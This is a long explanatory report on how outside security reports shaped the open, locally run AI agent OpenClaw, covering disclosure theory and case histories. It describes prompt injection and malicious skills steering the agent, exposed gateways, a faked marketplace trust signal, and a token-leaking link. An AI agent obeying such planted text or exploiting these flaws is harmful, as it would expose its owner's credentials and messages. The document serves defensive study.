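# Public scrutiny of open, locally run AI agents: what outside reports find and how they set security priorities

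## Locally run agents and the path of a security report

A local agent is a program on a user's own machine that lets a language model run shell commands and use the user's files, browser and messaging accounts. The user states a goal in ordinary language, such as finding last month's invoices and sending them to an accountant, and the program prompts the model for one action after another until the job is done. Several of these programs, including OpenClaw, Nanobot and PicoClaw, have public source code, so anyone can search them for security flaws. A community report is a security finding from anyone other than the project's maintainers, whether or not that person is paid and whether the finding was made by hand or by machine.

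"Local" describes where the program runs and what it can reach. The language model often runs elsewhere. OpenClaw can send its prompts to a commercial service such as Claude or GPT, although it can also use a model on the user's own hardware.

OpenClaw is the best documented of these agents. Peter Steinberger began it as a weekend project in November 2025. It was released as Clawdbot, renamed Moltbot in January 2026 after a trademark dispute, and renamed OpenClaw on 29 January, according to *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026). GitHub, a site that hosts software projects, reports in *OpenClaw went viral. Meet the maintainers building and securing it* (2026) that by 26 August 2026 the project's repository had about 388,000 stars (bookmarks from interested users), 81,000 forks (copies that other people can modify) and more than 80,000 commits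 (recorded changes to the code). Stars measure attention, so they suggest how many people might look for a flaw, but they don't show how many have installed OpenClaw and would be at risk from one.

The project's source code, change history and issue tracker are all public, so a reader can compare the program before and after any repair and see the bugs and requests that users post. ClawHub, the project's marketplace, distributes skills by outside authors. A skill is an add-on, often only written instructions, that gives an agent a new ability. Other parts of the system are not public, including the inside of a commercial model, the settings on each user's machine, and security reports that the maintainers have not yet published.

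### One message through OpenClaw

Suppose a user sends the agent a Telegram message asking it to read a supplier's web page and save the prices to a file. The message first reaches a channel adapter, the code that connects OpenClaw to one messaging platform. The adapter checks the sender against an allowlist of people who may use the agent, works out which conversation the message belongs to, and passes it on. The adapter receives only a sender's identity and some text from outside, but under OpenClaw's *Security trust model*, everyone who can message an agent with tools shares that agent's authority to use them. An adapter that identifies people by a name they can change may therefore give a stranger the owner's powers. Suwansathit and colleagues found this mistake recurring among OpenClaw's 15 adapters, each of which does its own checking.

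The next part of OpenClaw is the gateway, which authenticates connections and passes messages between users, the model and the machine. One long-running gateway process holds all the owner's messaging accounts. According to OpenClaw's *Gateway architecture*, the gateway listens only for connections from the same machine by default, and new devices need approval before they can join, although it can automatically approve direct connections from the same machine. Unknown programs can send connection requests to the gateway, and a caller who passes as the operator gets the widest access in the system, reaching everything behind the gateway.

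The message then enters the agent runtime, the ordinary code around the model. The runtime builds prompts, reads the model's output, runs tools and checks permissions. Each prompt combines OpenClaw's standing instructions, the text of installed skills, background files and the earlier conversation. The model cannot reliably tell the owner's wishes from text that someone else wrote into this material. In a prompt injection, the model obeys text from an untrusted source as if it were its user's instruction. A malicious skill can have the same effect without hiding its instructions, because the runtime treats the instructions in a loaded skill as trusted.

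The model outputs either text or a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and supplies its arguments. In the example, the tool call is a request to fetch the supplier's page. The runtime reads the request and carries it out, since the model cannot act on the machine directly. Anything that influences the model therefore also influences the machine, unless a check intervenes. *GHSA-cwj3-vqpp-pmxr* (OSV, 2026), an advisory that records one security flaw in OpenClaw, describes the model as "not a trusted principal". OSV is a public database of flaws in open-source software, and the prefix GHSA refers to GitHub's numbering of advisories.

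According to OpenClaw's *Agent loop*, the runtime checks a tool's arguments against its schema, a description of the form they must take, before the tool runs. A schema can reject a number where the tool needs a file name, but it cannot distinguish a file containing a shopping list from one containing a private key, so other code has to decide which files, addresses and commands a call may reach. GitLab's *GHSA-grc3-2j34-p6gm* (2026) describes a lapse in this control that meant OpenClaw could send the gateway's own credentials to a model-supplied address on the same machine.

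Shell commands also require permission. A command runs only if the policy and the allowlist of commands permit it and, where the settings require it, the user approves. The defaults in OpenClaw's *Exec approvals* are loose on the host machine, where the standard policy is "full", which requires no allowlist match, and approval prompts are off. In a sandbox, a closed environment meant to contain the agent's actions, the default is to deny commands. The project describes the open setting on the host as a deliberate convenience for a single trusted owner.

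The command runs either in a container or directly in the user's shell. The agent then adds the command's output and the text of the supplier's page to the prompt for the model's next step, so the path is a loop. That prompt now contains a web page that nobody has vetted alongside the owner's instructions, and the next tool call may be a shell command.

### Why an ordinary coding error matters more

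*Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reduces these points where data meets the agent's powers to five yes-or-no questions. Is this text safe to place among trusted instructions? Is this argument safe to execute? Does the action stay inside its permitted area? Is this outgoing request, log line or error message safe to emit? May this caller use this function? A flaw in the runtime is usually a missing check for one of these questions, or a check that runs after the action it should have prevented.

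Such faults have long been familiar. In path traversal, for instance, a program accepts a file path without confining it to the proper folder. GitHub's *A year of open source vulnerability trends* lists 214 cases among the advisories GitHub reviewed in 2025, making it the second most common type of flaw. Zhang and colleagues distinguish the agent by the authority its faulty code has. Every stage of the runtime has the same rights on the machine as the whole program, so no internal barrier contains a fault in any one stage. The agent can therefore be unsafe even when each component is sound. For example, a sandbox gives no protection if the code that locates a tool does so outside the sandbox.

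An agent's authority only partly explains why its flaws are serious, since on most desktop systems a text editor also runs with its user's rights. The agent also reads messages and web pages from strangers, turns text into commands, and has access to the user's stored credentials. A missing path check that would be a nuisance in a text editor can therefore let an outsider read the user's passwords when it occurs in an agent.

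### From discovery to update

Peter Girnus found a flaw in OpenClaw's canvas tool, which displays content the agent has prepared, while working for the Zero Day Initiative, a vulnerability research programme run by the security company Trend Micro. The tool accepted a file path without checking it, so a caller with valid credentials could obtain any file the gateway could read. The report identified prompt injection as the main route, because the agent holds the credentials and planted text could steer it into making the request. According to the Zero Day Initiative's *OpenClaw Canvas Path Traversal Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), the programme reported the flaw to the project on 20 February 2026.

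Reports of this sort normally begin in private. OpenClaw asks finders to email their reports and post nothing publicly until a fix exists, and tells them to expect credit. GitHub's *Privately report vulnerabilities to repository maintainers* (2022) introduced a second channel. If a public project has turned the feature on, anyone can submit a private report, which appears in the maintainers' list of advisories under the label "Needs triage".

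Triage means deciding whether a report is real, how serious it is and how soon to act on it. Maintainers judge reports against the project's trust model, which states whom and what the software trusts and so determines what counts as a flaw. Careful reporters prepare for this assessment. For example, one OpenClaw report in GitLab's database identifies the exact release tested, explains why three earlier advisories do not cover the finding, and argues that the finding falls within the project's scope.

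Maintainers also attach a severity score from 0 to 10, under a standard named CVSS. The score is less exact than it looks, because it can change with the version of the standard. The canvas flaw has a score of 7.1, "high", in OSV's *GHSA-jq4x-98m3-ggq6* (2026) and 6.5, "medium", in OSV's *CVE-2026-3689* (2026), which uses a different version. A company that installs only "high" fixes at once would have installed this one immediately or put it off, depending on which record it read.

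Once the maintainers accept a report, it becomes a draft advisory. The reporter stays in the discussion, and the maintainers can prepare the fix in a temporary private copy of the code, as GitHub's *Repository security advisories* describes. They then release a new version and publish the advisory, but only the project's collaborators can read the discussion that led to it. For the canvas flaw, this process took about a day. The project fixed the flaw in version 2026.2.21 (OpenClaw numbers its versions by date) and published the advisory on 21 February, as GitHub's *OpenClaw Canvas Path Traversal Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) records.

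The news took longer to spread. GitHub added the advisory to its central database on 2 March. The Zero Day Initiative issued its own notice on 30 March and labelled it a coordinated release, although the project's advisory had been public for five weeks. The flaw's entry in CVE, the international catalogue of publicly known software flaws, appeared on 11 April, seven weeks after the fix.

Not every advisory gets a CVE identifier, because a maintainer has to request one. GitHub, which can assign them, usually reviews a request within 72 hours. Gooding (2026), in *OpenClaw Advisory Surge Highlights Gaps Between GHSA and CVE Tracking*, reported that OpenClaw had published more than 200 advisories within three weeks of going viral. Only a portion had CVE identifiers, so an organisation that watched only the CVE catalogue would have missed the rest.

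In the last stage, users update the software on their own machines, but the earlier stages don't guarantee that they will. GitHub may send automatic alerts about a published advisory, but these go to software projects that depend on the affected package. A person who simply installed OpenClaw on a laptop has to learn of the new version some other way.

### Coordinated, full and quiet

The canvas flaw went through coordinated disclosure, in which a flaw is first reported privately and then published after a fix or an agreed deadline. The period of secrecy while the maintainers prepare a fix is called an embargo. GitHub's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure (CVD) for open source projects* (2022) describes how some projects assign a small team to keep reports confidential during this period. The embargo on the canvas flaw lasted about a day, though the Zero Day Initiative had allowed up to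 120 days. If that deadline had passed without a fix, the Initiative would have published a limited notice with its own advice on protection. Deadlines prevent maintainers from keeping a flaw secret indefinitely by doing nothing. According to GitHub's *Coordinated disclosure of security vulnerabilities*, reporters may publish without the maintainers' agreement if the maintainers have not replied or have asked for too long a delay.

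In full disclosure, the finder publishes a flaw immediately, without first reporting it privately or waiting for a fix, so users and attackers learn of it at the same time. Some finders choose this on principle, but GitHub notes that others may feel forced into it because a project gives no clear way to contact it privately.

A quiet fix departs from the usual path near the end. The maintainers repair the flaw and release the new version, but don't announce that it closes a security hole. GitHub describes this as not uncommon and warns that it causes trouble for people who build on the software, who have no reason to hurry an update that looks routine. In an open project, a quiet fix also does little to hide the flaw, because the changed lines are in the public history, where a skilled reader can often work out what they repair.

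### Who reports, and what they gain

OpenClaw paid nobody for reports in early 2026, so the people who reported flaws had to have a motive other than the project's money. Its security policy at the time described the project as a "labor of love" with no bug bounty (cash rewards for reporting flaws) and asked people to send fixes instead. Payment is an established motive elsewhere. According to AISLE, a company that sells an AI system for finding flaws, the curl file-transfer project paid more than $90,000 for 81 discoveries before a flood of worthless AI-written submissions led it to close its bounty.

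Hobbyist users mostly want the program to work. According to Vincent Koc, a maintainer, a good proportion of the first-time code contributions OpenClaw accepted came from non-developers with a specific problem to solve. Koc was speaking of contributions in general, so his remark is weak evidence about security reports.

For independent researchers, the reward is reputation. Koc, now chief architect at the OpenClaw Foundation, came to the project through security after failing to interest its founder: "how else can I get his attention? Security." Steinberger is more sour about this motive, writing on OpenClaw's site that "Every CVE against OpenClaw is a career trophy". He has to deal with the reports, which may color his view, but the incentive he describes is real. A named credit in a public record is useful to someone looking for work, whether the flaw was serious or trivial.

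Security firms gain customers from reporting flaws, and can sometimes protect their existing customers earlier than other users. Trend Micro's Zero Day Initiative promises not to resell the details of a flaw, but once it has told the software's maker, Trend Micro protects its own customers through its intrusion prevention products, so they may have a defence while everyone else waits for the fix.

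Academics gain publications, and they often contribute a method or a pattern more than a single flaw. Zhang and colleagues at the University at Buffalo turned 446 published OpenClaw advisories into a test set for automated code-checking rules. Such work depends on earlier reporters having published their findings.

Operators of AI scanners can use security reports to demonstrate their products. AISLE checked the credits on OpenClaw's first 73 published advisories and found that it had 15, ahead of Koc with nine, while reporters outside the top six shared 31. Its sales page now advertises that it ranked first. Ranking reporters by number of advisories encourages operators to file many reports, and an operator with a poor scanner can file a great many with almost no effort. Some operators have a person check the findings first. Under OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy*, a security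 engineer reviews each machine finding before it goes out. OpenAI has closer ties to OpenClaw than most reporters do, since it supplies the project with a scanner and employs Steinberger.

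## Theoretical arguments for and against outside scrutiny

The dispute over whether outsiders should see how a security system works began with ciphers. In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs advised designers of military ciphers to assume that the enemy knows the system, and so to rely only on the secrecy of the key. In *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)*, the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson traces the argument about publishing source code to this advice.

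Kerckhoffs's conclusion assumes that enemies eventually learn any widely used design and that a leaked key is easier to replace than a design. OpenClaw's design is already public, and its keys are the passwords and tokens on each user's machine, which the published code does not reveal. But the argument covers only a sound design. If developers forget to check a file path, the flaw is an unintended secret that users cannot replace as they would a key. The argument is a good reason for a project not to rely on hidden code, but it gives no reason to expect flawed code to become safer because people can read it.

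Hiding the code can still cause security problems later. Anderson gives the example of the processors that protect cash-machine PINs. Few people outside the payment industry examined these processors until late 2000. After the first attacks were published, researchers soon found many more, and the technology became largely ineffective.

### Many eyes

Eric Raymond made the stronger claim that openness gets flaws fixed. In *Release Early, Release Often*, a chapter of his essay on how volunteers built Linux, he wrote that "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow." He called this Linus's Law, after Linus Torvalds, who started Linux. The longer version in *The Cathedral and The Bazaar* says that with a large enough base of testers and co-developers, "almost every problem" will be understood quickly and have a fix that is obvious to someone. Torvalds corrected an early version, telling Raymond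 that the person who finds a problem is often not the one who understands it, and that finding it is the bigger challenge.

The argument for outside scrutiny assumes that enough people are looking, and that assumption is weak for security flaws. An ordinary bug crashes the program or loses a file, so everyone who uses the software is also testing it. Eric Rescorla points out in *Is finding security holes a good idea?* (2004) that security flaws rarely show themselves in normal use, so somebody has to look for them. OpenClaw's GitHub stars are therefore a poor measure of how many people are looking for its security flaws. Anderson adds that volunteers mostly fix what irritates them, so dull parts of a system may get far less attention from friendly readers than from a hostile government.

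Some cases do support Raymond's view. *The Mathematics of Obscurity* (Härtig, Hamann and Roitzsch, 2010) describes the Interbase database, which contained a back-door account for years. Readers found it soon after the code became public. But a back door is easier to recognise than a missing check, so Interbase is an example favourable to his view.

Adding readers also brings diminishing returns. If each reader has a probability p of finding a particular flaw, the probability that at least one of d independent readers finds it is 1 − (1 − p)^d. When p is 1%, this probability is 63% for a hundred readers, 87% for two hundred and 95% for three hundred.

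### Equal help to attackers and defenders

Attackers can read public code too. Anderson argued in *Security in Open versus Closed Systems* (2002) that, under certain conditions, openness helps attackers and defenders equally.

In Anderson's model of testing, a flaw that testers find at a rate E has a probability e^(−Et) of remaining hidden after t hours, so the easy flaws tend to be found first. He shows that in a large program whose flaws vary widely in difficulty, the chance of finding a flaw in the next hour falls only as K/t, where K depends on the initial quality of the code. After ten times as much testing, that chance is a tenth of what it was.

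Suppose the source is closed and every search goes five times more slowly. In 10,000 hours the testers do only 2,000 hours' worth of effective work, so the program they release has five times the flaw rate. But the attacker also searches five times more slowly. In general, if closing the source makes searching λ times harder, the attacker finds flaws at a rate of (λK/t) × (1/λ) = K/t, the same as with open source.

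Anderson's theorem rests on four assumptions: there are enough bugs for statistics to apply, the bugs are independent and identically distributed, people discover them at random, and developers fix them as soon as they are found. He meant the theorem to direct attention to cases where these assumptions fail. The last assumption fails in most projects. For example, he notes that IBM used to fix a mainframe bug the eighth time someone reported it.

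The K/t rule also holds only once a program's code has stabilized, and OpenClaw's has changed far too often for that. Most bugs are in new code, and public source makes new code easier to spot. For a short time after each change, defenders and attackers compete to find the new bugs first, and the theorem does not predict which side will succeed.

Another premise is that closing the source slows both sides equally, although a company can always read its own code. Anderson answered that a few dozen paid testers matter little compared with tens of thousands of outsiders trying the finished product. This answer is weaker now that a company can run AI scanners on its private source continuously. Härtig and colleagues instead assume that, for closed software, defenders have the source and attackers have only the compiled program.

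### One flaw against a million

An attacker who searches for flaws as fast as the defenders still has a better chance of success, because the attacker needs only one flaw they have missed, while they have to find that particular flaw among all the others. Anderson illustrated this in *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001) with a program that has a million bugs, each taking a billion hours to find on average.

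Somewhere in the program, then, one bug turns up per 1,000 hours of search. An attacker with a day job and 1,000 spare hours a year expects to find one. The defenders have the source code, dozens of PhDs and ten million hours, and find about 10,000. That is 1% of the bugs, so they have about a 1% chance of having found the attacker's. (Anderson's text gives 100,000 and 10%, but his own inputs produce the smaller figures.)

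AI changes the number of hours each side can search. The table extends Anderson's example to show how many flaws the attacker can expect to know about after a year that the defenders have not found. In this example, the defenders repair each flaw as soon as they find it.

| Search effort multiplied by | Both sides | Defenders only | Attacker only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 10 | 9.0 | 0.90 | 9.9 |
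| 100 | 37 | 0.37 | 99 |
| 1,000 | 0.05 | 0.00005 | 990 |

When both sides speed up equally, the number of flaws the attacker can use rises before it falls. At 100 times the original effort, the attacker finds 100 flaws, but defenders have found 63% of all flaws, which leaves the attacker 37 to use. In this example, equal access to better tools leaves defenders worse off until both sides reach about 650 times the original effort, when defenders have found nearly all the flaws.

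The assumption about repairs matters even more. If searching increases a hundredfold, the defenders have 632,000 flaws to fix. Anderson joked that Microsoft would have started filtering out their messages long before that. If the defenders can repair only 10,000 flaws a year, chosen without regard to what attackers are likely to find, the attacker keeps 99 of the 100 flaws and the extra searching achieves almost nothing.

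His example is extreme because all the bugs are equally hard to find. Real flaws vary, and attackers and defenders both tend to find the easy ones. If a flaw takes a million hours to find on average instead of a billion, the chance that defenders still miss it after ten million hours is e^(−10), or about 1 in 22,000. So outside scrutiny is much better at removing the flaws a casual attacker would find than at stopping someone who needs only one obscure flaw.

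Anderson also described ways around this problem. A single repair may remove a whole class of bugs. For example, a new compiler might remove every stack overflow, an error in which too much input overwrites a program's memory. Developers can also make the security-critical part of a system small enough to search completely. In OpenClaw, one shared identity check for all 15 messaging adapters would protect more than 15 separate repairs would, because it would also cover adapters added later. A report that reveals a repeated mistake can therefore be more useful than its severity score indicates.

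Härtig and colleagues reach a similarly pessimistic result in a model of attackers and defenders racing to find errors. Even an unlimited number of defenders cannot raise their chance of winning above a certain limit. But attackers win in this model if they find any exploitable error first, so cutting a project's usable flaws from fifty to two doesn't count as an improvement, even though it would matter to most users.

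### Whether finding flaws reduces harm

Rescorla asked whether searching for security flaws does any good. Publishing a flaw also informs attackers, and many users are slow to update, so if nobody else would have found the flaw, not publishing it would have been safer.

He put the choice as a comparison of expected costs. Let C_pub be the damage from attacks after publication, and C_priv the damage that attackers do beforehand if they discover the flaw themselves. Let p be the chance that they do. A finder who discloses brings about C_pub for certain. A finder who keeps quiet risks both kinds of damage, but only with probability p. Disclosure therefore reduces harm only if

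p × (C_priv + C_pub) > C_pub.

If public attacks would do 100 units of damage and private ones 50, disclosing a flaw reduces the expected damage only if the chance that attackers would rediscover it exceeds two-thirds. Rescorla thought this chance was usually far lower, because a large program has many flaws and different people search different parts of it.

To test this, he examined 1,391 flaws in ICAT, a US government index, and looked separately at four operating system releases. If searching were using up the supply of flaws, discoveries should have declined as each release aged. He found no significant decline in any of the four. Even when he analysed the whole data set in the way most favourable to disclosure, half the flaws were still undiscovered after about two and a half years. The main weakness is that he could not measure how much effort went into searching. A steady rate of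 discovery could mean an endless supply of flaws, or a shrinking one with more people searching it.

Rescorla's critics disputed different premises of his argument. In a mailing-list exchange with him, Thor Lancelot Simon denied that people find bugs independently, because in his experience the bugs he found were the ones others were likely to find. Rescorla conceded that the rate of rediscovery was an open question. Birger Toedtmann, writing to Rescorla the same month, disputed the assumption that private attacks do little damage, arguing that a small group can do a great deal of damage if it automates them.

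Ozment (2005), in *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting*, used more careful dates for flaws in the OpenBSD operating system and found signs that the supply of undiscovered flaws was shrinking, though his later work with Stuart Schechter found that the decline was slower and started later. He also showed from Microsoft's patch announcements that separate people often found the same flaw within a fairly short time. This weakens Rescorla's claim that rediscovery is negligible, but does not establish that it is common enough to satisfy his inequality.

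Later estimates from the research organisation RAND, quoted by the security company Flashpoint, again give some support to Rescorla's position. RAND estimated that someone else has about a 5.7% chance each year of finding a given secret flaw, and that such flaws last 6.9 years on average before publication. At the one-year probability, private attacks would have to do more than 16 times the damage of public ones to justify disclosure. Over 6.9 years, the probability rises to about a third, and private attacks would need to do only twice the damage.

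AI scanners may have overturned Rescorla's premise that flaws are rarely rediscovered, at least for the flaws they can find. New Linux documentation, quoted in Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds* in 2026, reports that such bugs "systematically surface simultaneously across multiple researchers, often on the same day". If the chance of rediscovery is 90%, disclosure reduces the expected harm once private attacks do more than a ninth of the damage of public ones. The Linux evidence covers only researchers who reported what they found, but attackers can run similar tools and would probably find the same bugs. A flaw that took a person weeks of unusual work to find may still be unlikely to be rediscovered.

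Rescorla limited his conclusion to research that finds new examples of known kinds of flaw, such as another path traversal. His objection doesn't apply to research that reveals a new kind of flaw, as the first demonstrations of prompt injection did, or a better defence. He also allowed that quiet fixes might change his calculation, but thought them generally impossible in open source.

### Estimating how many flaws remain

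Much of this turns on how many flaws are left, and duplicate reports offer a way to estimate that. Suppose two teams search the same version of an agent independently. One finds 40 flaws, the other finds 30, and 6 appear on both lists. The second team has found 6 of the first team's 40, or 15%. If it found 15% of all the flaws, its 30 imply a total of 200:

40 × 30 / 6 = 200.

Together the teams have found 64 different flaws, which leaves about 136 undiscovered. This estimate is rough because the teams found so few of the same flaws. Four shared flaws would have given an estimated total of 300, and eight would have given 150.

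The estimate is too low when the teams run similar scanners. Suppose there are 200 flaws, but both tools recognise the same few patterns, so the teams share 24 findings instead of 6. The formula then gives 50. The teams have already found 46 different flaws, so the project appears to have four left when it has 154. A high rate of duplicates may only mean that the teams used the same tool. Flaws that are easy to find also make the estimate too low. If the teams divide up the code, the estimate is too high because their findings seldom overlap.

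Ozment, in *Improving Vulnerability Discovery Models*, likewise objects that much of the statistical work on flaws wrongly treats discoveries as independent. The Linux reports are clearly dependent. Torvalds, quoted in TechRadar's *'Almost entirely unmanageable'*, describes "enormous duplication due to different people finding the same things with the same tools". A project that wants a usable estimate would do better to compare a scanner's findings with a human reviewer's than with a second scanner's. It would also have to keep its duplicate reports, because public advisories usually record each flaw only once.

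### What a deadline does

*Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (Arora, Telang and Xu, 2008) uses economics to analyse how long maintainers should have before a privately reported flaw becomes public. In its model, a coordinating body sets a protected period and threatens to publish the flaw when it ends. The software's maker then decides how quickly to produce a patch.

In Arora and colleagues' model, a software maker under no outside pressure fixes flaws too slowly. Ozment explains that a fast patch costs the maker more than a slow one, while users suffer most of the attacks. The longer the patch takes, the more likely an attacker is to find the flaw independently. A deadline for publishing the flaw makes delay more expensive for the maker, and Arora and colleagues conclude that the best policy is neither immediate publication nor permanent secrecy.

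Some invented figures show why. Suppose producing a patch in T days takes the maintainer 900/T units of effort. Users lose 1 unit a day while the flaw is secret and 20 a day once it is public but unpatched. The maintainer bears a quarter of those losses, through complaints and damaged reputation, and picks the patch date that minimizes the total of effort and borne losses.

| Deadline | Patch arrives | Users' losses | Maintainer's effort | Total cost |
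|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Day 60 | 60 | 15 | 75 |
| 30 days | Day 30 | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| 5 days | Day 13 | 173 | 67 | 240 |
| Immediate publication | Day 13 | 268 | 67 | 335 |

A deadline protects users only if the maintainer can meet it. The 30-day deadline halves users' losses. The five-day deadline produces a faster patch but leaves users much worse off, because the maintainer misses it and attackers have eight days to exploit a public, unpatched flaw.

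Frequent rediscovery is a reason for shorter deadlines. If AI tools raised the daily loss during secrecy from 1 unit to 9, the ideal patch date would fall from day 30 to day 10. This maintainer would still take 13 days even under threat of publication. Patching faster would require making patches easier to produce, through more staff or AI that can write and test repairs, and a volunteer project may have neither.

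Ozment faults Arora and colleagues for not weighing the harm of early disclosure against the actual risk of rediscovery, the size of which Rescorla disputed. Their model also does not show how quickly attackers act after publication, which has to be measured. Arora and colleagues did allow for users who never install the patch, and their conclusions still held.

Ozment also describes a later model, by Hasan Cavusoglu and colleagues, in which the right deadline for a flaw depends on how hard it is to repair, how dangerous it is and who uses the software. When a flaw affects several makers' products, no deadline can guarantee that all of them will patch it. A deadline that hurries OpenClaw's maintainers also puts no pressure on someone who forked the faulty code and stopped updating it.

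## Case reports from OpenClaw: who found the first flaws and what changed

Between late January and May 2026, an independent researcher and several security companies reported serious flaws in OpenClaw. The project's commits and release notes are public, so anyone can check what changed after each report. Most reports led to a patch, which fixes a single flaw. A few fixes went further and changed a default setting, the design of a component or who was in charge of security. These changes can also protect against flaws that nobody has found yet.

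Timing alone is weak evidence that a report caused a change, because OpenClaw was releasing a new version every few days anyway. Better evidence comes from the release notes, where maintainers often thank the person behind a fix, and from commits co-written by the person who found the flaw.

### Gateways open to the internet

In late January, Jamieson O'Reilly, founder of the security-testing company Dvuln, found hundreds of OpenClaw gateways that strangers could reach over the internet. Of those he examined by hand, eight had no authentication and let anyone run commands, according to a report by Connor Jones quoted in *Deploying Moltbot (Formerly Clawdbot)* (2026). O'Reilly told Krebs on Security (2026) that an intruder could also take the agent's credentials, read months of private messages and alter what the owner saw.

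Some owners had set up their agents carelessly, but OpenClaw also had a flaw. Its gateway automatically trusted connections from its own machine. An owner who wants to reach the agent from elsewhere may use a reverse proxy, a program that accepts connections from the internet and passes them on to the gateway. If the proxy runs on the same machine as the gateway, every visitor appears to be local. A commenter on Hacker News thought that connecting to an agent required approval "unless you're coming from localhost", meaning the same machine, but with such a proxy that exception applied to every visitor.

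O'Reilly described the problem in a public post on X and helped write the fix. In *fix(gateway): prevent auth bypass when behind unconfigured reverse proxy*, orlyjamie (O'Reilly's GitHub account) and Steinberger explain that the gateway no longer treats a connection as local if it came through a proxy that the owner has not listed as trusted. If the gateway also has no password or token, it refuses the connection. The fix shipped in version 2026.1.24-3, and the maintainers thank O'Reilly for it in OpenClaw's *Changelog* (2026).

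This patch clearly came from his report, although it built on existing defences. OpenClaw already had a setting for listing trusted proxies and a command that checked an installation for risky settings. The flaw was in how the gateway behaved when an owner had never changed the proxy setting.

Version 2026.1.29 made a larger change by removing the option to run the gateway without authentication. Owners now needed a token or password unless they connected through Tailscale, a private-network service that can identify its users. The maintainers listed this as a breaking change, meaning some existing installations would stop working until their owners adjusted them. Because the new requirement applies by default, it also protects owners who never read security notices.

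It is less certain that O'Reilly caused this change, because the changelog entry has no name attached. The new rule did extend his patch, which had refused unauthenticated connections only when they came through an unlisted proxy. The project had also been loosening access just before, when version 2026.1.24 added a setting that let OpenClaw's control page, the web page where an owner manages the agent, skip device approval. But another contributor, Alex-Alaniz, wrote a warning about unauthenticated gateways for the same release, so O'Reilly wasn't the only one working on the problem. According to AISLE, there was also a wider shift in January from access that was open by default to access that required pairing first. O'Reilly's posts probably sped up the new default, but the records prove only that he caused the patch.

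In mid-February the project made the stricter rule easier to comply with. According to Juan Carlos Munera's *OpenClaw Security Evolution* (2026), version 2026.2.12 automatically generates a token if the owner has not set any credentials.

The original mistake remained elsewhere in the code. BlueBubbles, an optional add-on that connects OpenClaw to iMessage, accepted requests from the machine it ran on even when the password was wrong or missing. GitHub's *OpenClaw has a webhook auth bypass* (2026) describes the same failure behind a reverse proxy and lists 2026.2.12 as the fixed version. AISLE also reported the add-on's flaw, as recorded in GitLab's *CVE-2026-26316* (2026). O'Reilly had already described this kind of error in public, but the January patch covered only the gateway's own connections.

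### The skill marketplace

O'Reilly's next two posts were about ClawHub, the marketplace for skills. 404 Media's *Silicon Valley's Favorite New AI Agent Has Serious Security Flaws* describes how he published a skill called "What Would Elon Do" and wrote a script that added 4,000 downloads to its count. ClawHub displayed download counts as a sign of which skills were safe, so the inflated figure made his skill look trustworthy. Anyone who used it saw a harmless message announcing that they had been hacked. The experiment showed that anyone could fake the marketplace's main sign of trust, though the inflated count doesn't measure how many people he reached.

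For his third demonstration, O'Reilly uploaded an image file containing a script. 404 Media describes the script as running on the marketplace's servers, but O'Reilly called the flaw stored cross-site scripting, in which a site serves the script and each visitor's browser runs it. A hostile script can then take actions on the site as that visitor. O'Reilly said that Steinberger engaged with his reports immediately and started pushing fixes. OpenClaw's changelog covers the agent, not the marketplace website, so it doesn't give a date for a fix.

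On 7 February, according to Penligent's *OpenClaw + VirusTotal*, the project announced that it would scan every new skill with VirusTotal, Google's malware-scanning service. ClawHub packs the skill's files into one archive and computes a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any of the files change. If VirusTotal has already analysed that archive, it returns the earlier verdict. Otherwise ClawHub uploads the archive, and a language model examines the instructions and scripts for behaviour such as running code from elsewhere or reading sensitive data. ClawHub approves benign skills, puts a warning on suspicious ones and blocks malicious ones. It repeats the scan daily.

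OpenClaw acknowledged in the announcement that scanning would miss some attacks, including skills that tell the agent in ordinary language to do something harmful. This gap is serious because many skills consist only of written instructions. Scanning also doesn't address false download counts.

O'Reilly's demonstration was one of several reasons for the arrangement. iTnews' *Under malware threat, runaway AI agent project OpenClaw turns to Google's VirusTotal* reports that Jason Meller, of the password-manager company 1Password, had found that a popular "Twitter" skill led users to malware that steals data from Macs. *OpenClaw Adds VirusTotal Scanning to AI Agent Marketplace* (Underhill, 2026) links the change to reports of hundreds of malicious skills. The announcement mentions real attackers but not O'Reilly's experiment. The malware would probably have led to some kind of scanning even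 if O'Reilly had published nothing.

The VirusTotal arrangement added to scanning work already under way inside the agent. Version 2026.2.6 included a safety scanner for the code in skills and plugins, and the maintainers thank a contributor named abdelsfane in that version's entry.

The same announcement named O'Reilly as lead security adviser. He had already worked on fixes with Steinberger, and Munera describes him as the researcher who originally showed how easy it was to compromise OpenClaw. His reports very probably led to the appointment. The project also promised a threat model, a public security roadmap, details of an audit of all its code, and a formal process for handling reports. According to Munera, by mid-February it had a roadmap on GitHub and had committed to answering complete reports within 48 hours.

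O'Reilly's contribution in the job is harder to establish. Version 2026.2.12 came out on 13 February, six days after the announcement, with more than 40 security fixes, according to Munera. But by then AISLE and another company, Endor Labs, had sent in their own reports. Munera's list of the main fixes also includes one that had shipped two weeks earlier, so the list is only a rough guide to what the release contained.

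### A link that gave away the owner's token

The fix that Munera misplaced was for CVE-2026-25253, a flaw in the control page. The page accepted a new gateway address from a link, connected to that address immediately and sent the owner's access token with the connection. A stranger who persuaded an owner to open such a link could obtain the token, take control of the agent and switch off its safeguards. GitHub's *OpenClaw/Clawdbot has 1-Click RCE via Authentication Token Exfiltration From gatewayUrl* (2026) explains that the attack worked even on gateways that accepted only local connections, because the owner's own browser made the connection. (RCE stands for remote code execution, which means running commands on someone else's machine.)

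At least two companies found this flaw separately, both with automated tools. O'Reilly's posts prompted Ethiack, which sells automated security testing, to try its AI tester, Hackian, on a running copy of OpenClaw. Hackian confirmed the flaw in an hour and 44 minutes on 26 January, according to the timeline in *One-click RCE on OpenClaw in under 2 hours* (Branquinho, 2026). O'Reilly's posts thus contributed to a fix that he had no part in writing. Anderson described the same effect with cash-machine processors.

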